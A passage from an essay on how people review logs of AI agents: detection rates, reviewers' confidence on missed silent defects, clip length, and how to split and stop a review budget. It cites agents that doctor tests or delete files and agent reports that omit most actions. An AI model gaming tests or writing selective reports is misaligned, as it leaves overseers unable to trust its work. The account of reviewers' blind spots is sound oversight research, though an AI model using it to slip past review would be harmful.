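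The shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers of logs seldom get immediate feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier work that found the opposite effect when people sorted ambiguous items into categories without feedback. As a category became rarer, people included more borderline cases in it. A reviewer who has read 200 uneventful runs might similarly start to report clumsy searches as failures.

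### What a failure-rich queue does to misses and false alarms

If a selection method puts more failures in the queue, reviewers should miss a smaller share of them and wrongly flag a larger share of the sound runs. The total number of false alarms can still fall, because the queue contains fewer sound runs. The table applies the mammographers' error rates to 1,000 runs, purely as an illustration.

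| Queue | Failures in it | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% failures | 10 | 7 | 3 | 198 |
| 50% failures | 500 | 440 | 60 | 135 |

In the first queue, about 3 percent of the reviewer's reports are correct, and in the second, 77 percent.

A failure-rich queue might also make reviewers more alert to failures of other kinds. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had students look for rare targets on a screen full of similar shapes, and planted extra targets among the ordinary trials. After each planted trial, the students saw where the target had been. This improved detection of the ordinary targets, from 68.0 to 75.6 percent in one experiment.

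In another experiment, the students looked for two targets at once, a T and an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, detection of that kind improved the most, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain this. The students looked first at the shapes that resembled the target planted most often, but they did not inspect more shapes.

If reading logs works the same way, a queue full of doctored tests will make reviewers better at spotting doctored tests but not deleted files. A targeted queue could then help reviewers catch familiar failures without making hidden ones any easier to notice.

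Other remedies have worked less well. Becker and colleagues list several that did not reduce the effect, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering and showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

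### How well people spot faults in agents' work

Recent studies measured recognition directly, with discouraging results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

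Reviewers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They did some checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. Their checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in 5 of those they didn't realize what it meant. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79 percent of the misses, much like the viewers of Pac-Man clips, who were also confident on too little evidence.

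Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing what they had found, so the difference does not by itself show that slower reviewing helps reviewers catch more defects.

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as preliminary. If it holds up, alertness fades very quickly. A third of the tasks had silent defects, so someone reviewing a log with 1 percent failures might do worse than these participants. But advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, so professional reviewers might do better.

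Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who returned to a finished run of a web-browsing agent and had to decide whether its answer was right. Participants caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, and 52 percent with a third kind of summary, although the tasks differed between summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

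The researchers then built an interface that linked the checklist to the full log and tested it on 12 new people. When participants caught an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary log. But the reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. In the formula, the new interface reduced $c$ but did not change $h$.

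Recognition also depends on what reviewers have to decide. Researchers often report agreement between annotators as kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), people with a list of requirements and the full record agreed well on whether a run had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators who marked individual errors in long runs reached only 0.54. Agreement on the types of error in *AlphaDiana* was 0.47. Experts judging how useful trajectories were in the *Signals* study also agreed only moderately. So people can apply a clear standard to a whole run fairly consistently, but a list of requirements won't cover a hidden failure mode.

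A judge's verdict can save time but lower recognition, because reviewers may simply accept it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer who could see automatic labels confirmed all of them in a single step for 67 of 90 runs. The labels may have been right, but confirming them this way is weak evidence that the reviewer checked them. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) guarded against this by having human reviewers give their own verdicts before they saw the judge's. They took about 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory.

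### How much of a run to show

A reviewer with ten minutes can only skim a long run, whether or not a program has chosen the passages. The failed runs of search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) contain 65,100 tokens on average, or very roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed. *SearchAuditor* used a language model to propose suspicious regions, which people then checked against the run and could correct or reject.

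A single action takes seconds to read but, like the false tip in Philadelphia, can look harmless out of context. A short clip restores some of that context. Dubois and colleagues suggest that about five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be more helpful than the entire transcript. In a run of 34 steps, such a clip has 11 steps, or about a third. If it takes a third of the time to review, the reviewer finds more failures per hour as long as they recognize more than a third of the failures that a full reading would reveal. A reviewer could probably recognize many failures from a clip, provided the program has picked the right moment. But a clip can leave out an instruction from the beginning of the run or a consequence at the end, and reviewing more such clips won't reveal failures that depend on what they omit.

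Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts so that a reviewer can cover more of them. The end often contains a report by the agent, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) shows that in 5,115 sessions, these reports mentioned on average only 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. A report that short has to leave out most actions, but the agent decides which ones.

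A full transcript preserves the order of events, but the reader still has to judge which statements have supporting evidence. *Hearsay* (2026) tested this mainly with language models as readers. They agreed more about what had gone wrong than about where their evidence came from, and all of them overrated that evidence. The transcript also leaves out anything the agent never looked at, such as a web page with the correct price.

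Reviewers could use short clips to decide which runs to read in full. They could also read a few of the other runs in full, because some failures look harmless in every clip.

### One log, three failure modes

The following example is invented, but it shows how much depends on the kind of failure. A log of 10,000 trajectories contains three hidden failure modes:

- a noisy one, with repeated errors and angry customers, in 100 trajectories;
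- a quiet one, without any warning signs, in 50 trajectories, all from one version of the agent;
- a single trajectory in which something else went wrong.

As with the exploits in Commit0, if a reviewer reads $N$ items in random order and $K$ of them are failures, the first failure appears at position $(N+1)/(K+1)$ on average. This is because the failures divide the $N-K$ sound items into $K+1$ stretches of equal average length, and the reviewer reads one stretch before reaching the first failure.

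Suppose a program that looks for warning signs flags 2,000 trajectories, including all 100 noisy failures but no failures of the other two kinds. A comparison between versions produces a cluster of 200 trajectories, including all 50 quiet failures but no failures of the other kinds. Reviewers read each set in random order. The table shows how many trajectories they read on average to find the first failure of each kind.

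| What reviewers read | Noisy failure | Quiet failure | Single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole log in random order | 99 | 196 | 5,000 |
| The 2,000 flagged trajectories | 20 | never | never |
| The cluster of 200 | never | 4 | never |

Each targeted method is far faster than random review for one kind of failure and useless for the other two. Only random review can find the single case, but reviewing 5,000 items at ten minutes each would take 833 hours.

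These figures assume that reviewers recognize every failure. If they recognize only a share $h$, the average position of the first failure they notice is roughly the figure in the table divided by $h$. If they recognize 80 percent of the noisy failures and 40 percent of the quiet ones, random review takes about 124 and 490 items respectively, review by warning signs takes about 25, and review of the cluster takes about 10. Reviewers have only one chance to notice the single case, so at 40 percent they would probably read the entire log and miss it.

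The figure of 4 for the cluster also assumes that reviewers know which cluster to open. If there were 15 clusters of this size and reviewers read one item from each in turn, they would reach the first quiet failure after about 52 items, still far fewer than 196.

### Splitting the budget

Overseers who don't know what kinds of failure a log contains can divide their time among several methods. If they always devote a share $r$ of their reading to random items, any failure that purely random review would have found after $m$ items will turn up after at most about $m/r$ items in total. With a 20 percent share, they read at most about five times as many items before finding the failure, and fewer if they find it sooner with a targeted method.

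In the example, reviewers could take 20 percent of their items at random, 40 percent from the flagged trajectories and 40 percent from the cluster. They would find the first noisy failure after about 50 items and the first quiet one after about 10, if not sooner. However, their chance of seeing the single case within 500 items would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent.

A fixed split wastes time once a method keeps producing the same failure. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) offers a rule for shifting effort, called Good-UCB. It belongs to a family of methods for *bandit problems*, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Applied to reviewing, with each selection method supplying its own stream of items, it works like this:

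1. Read a few items from every stream.
2. For each stream, count the failure modes that have appeared exactly once in all the reading so far, and appeared in that stream. Divide by the number of items read from it. This is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that its next item shows a new mode.
3. Add an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for streams with few items read.
4. Read the next item from the stream with the highest total, and update the figures.

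The allowance might be $C\sqrt{\ln t / n_i}$, where $t$ is the number of items read so far, $n_i$ is the number read from stream $i$, and $C$ sets how strongly the rule favors streams with few items read. With $C = 0.2$, the values after 40 items might be as follows.

| Stream | Items read | Modes seen once | Estimate | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
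| Warning signs | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Version comparison | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The next item comes from the version comparison. The warning signs may have produced eight failures by now, but if all eight are the same failure, they add nothing to the estimate. Without the allowance, a stream whose first few items happened to show nothing new might never be drawn from again.

To apply the rule here, reviewers should halve a stream's total if its items take twice as long to read. The estimate also assumes the items come in random order. In a ranked list the best items come first, so the estimate will be too high for the rest. Reviewers should keep the fixed random share whatever the totals are, because following the rule alone could lead them to drop the only stream that covers the whole log.

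A less formal version is already in use. Husain and Shankar describe a demonstration in which a coding agent groups traces and picks examples from each group for a person to label. As the person labels them, the agent updates its list of failure types and looks for similar or different cases.

### Deciding when to stop

The same estimate can help overseers decide when to stop reading. They should use only the random stream for this, since the others cover only part of the log. If two failure modes have each appeared exactly once in 200 random items, the chance that the next item shows a new mode is about 1 percent. At half an hour per item, finding a new mode would take about 50 hours. That much reading may be worthwhile for an agent that can delete customers' files but not for one that drafts newsletters.

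Overseers who follow this rule will nearly always stop before they find the single case, because it contributes only 0.01 percentage points to the unseen mass. If they worry about isolated disasters, they would do better to spend the remaining hours searching for situations that trigger such disasters.

The estimate also covers only failures that the reviewers would recognize. A tired reviewer who notices nothing new will drive it toward zero, even if the log still contains undiscovered failures. Overseers can check for this by planting known failures among the random items, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case had been inserted. Many countries require something similar at airports, where a system projects fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted failures, their recognition rate for failures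 of that kind is probably between 19 and 64 percent, so a week in which they find no failures shouldn't reassure overseers.

Planted failures only test whether reviewers recognize kinds of failure that somebody already knows. A second reader might also notice something new. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. If two reviewers each recognize 40 percent of failures and their misses are independent, together they recognize 64 percent. But they would find more by reading different runs. If each run contains one failure, they catch an average of 0.8 failures by reading one run each, and 0.64 by both reading the same run. A second reading therefore makes most sense for a short list with many failures, such as the cluster of 200, and less sense for a log of thousands of unopened runs.
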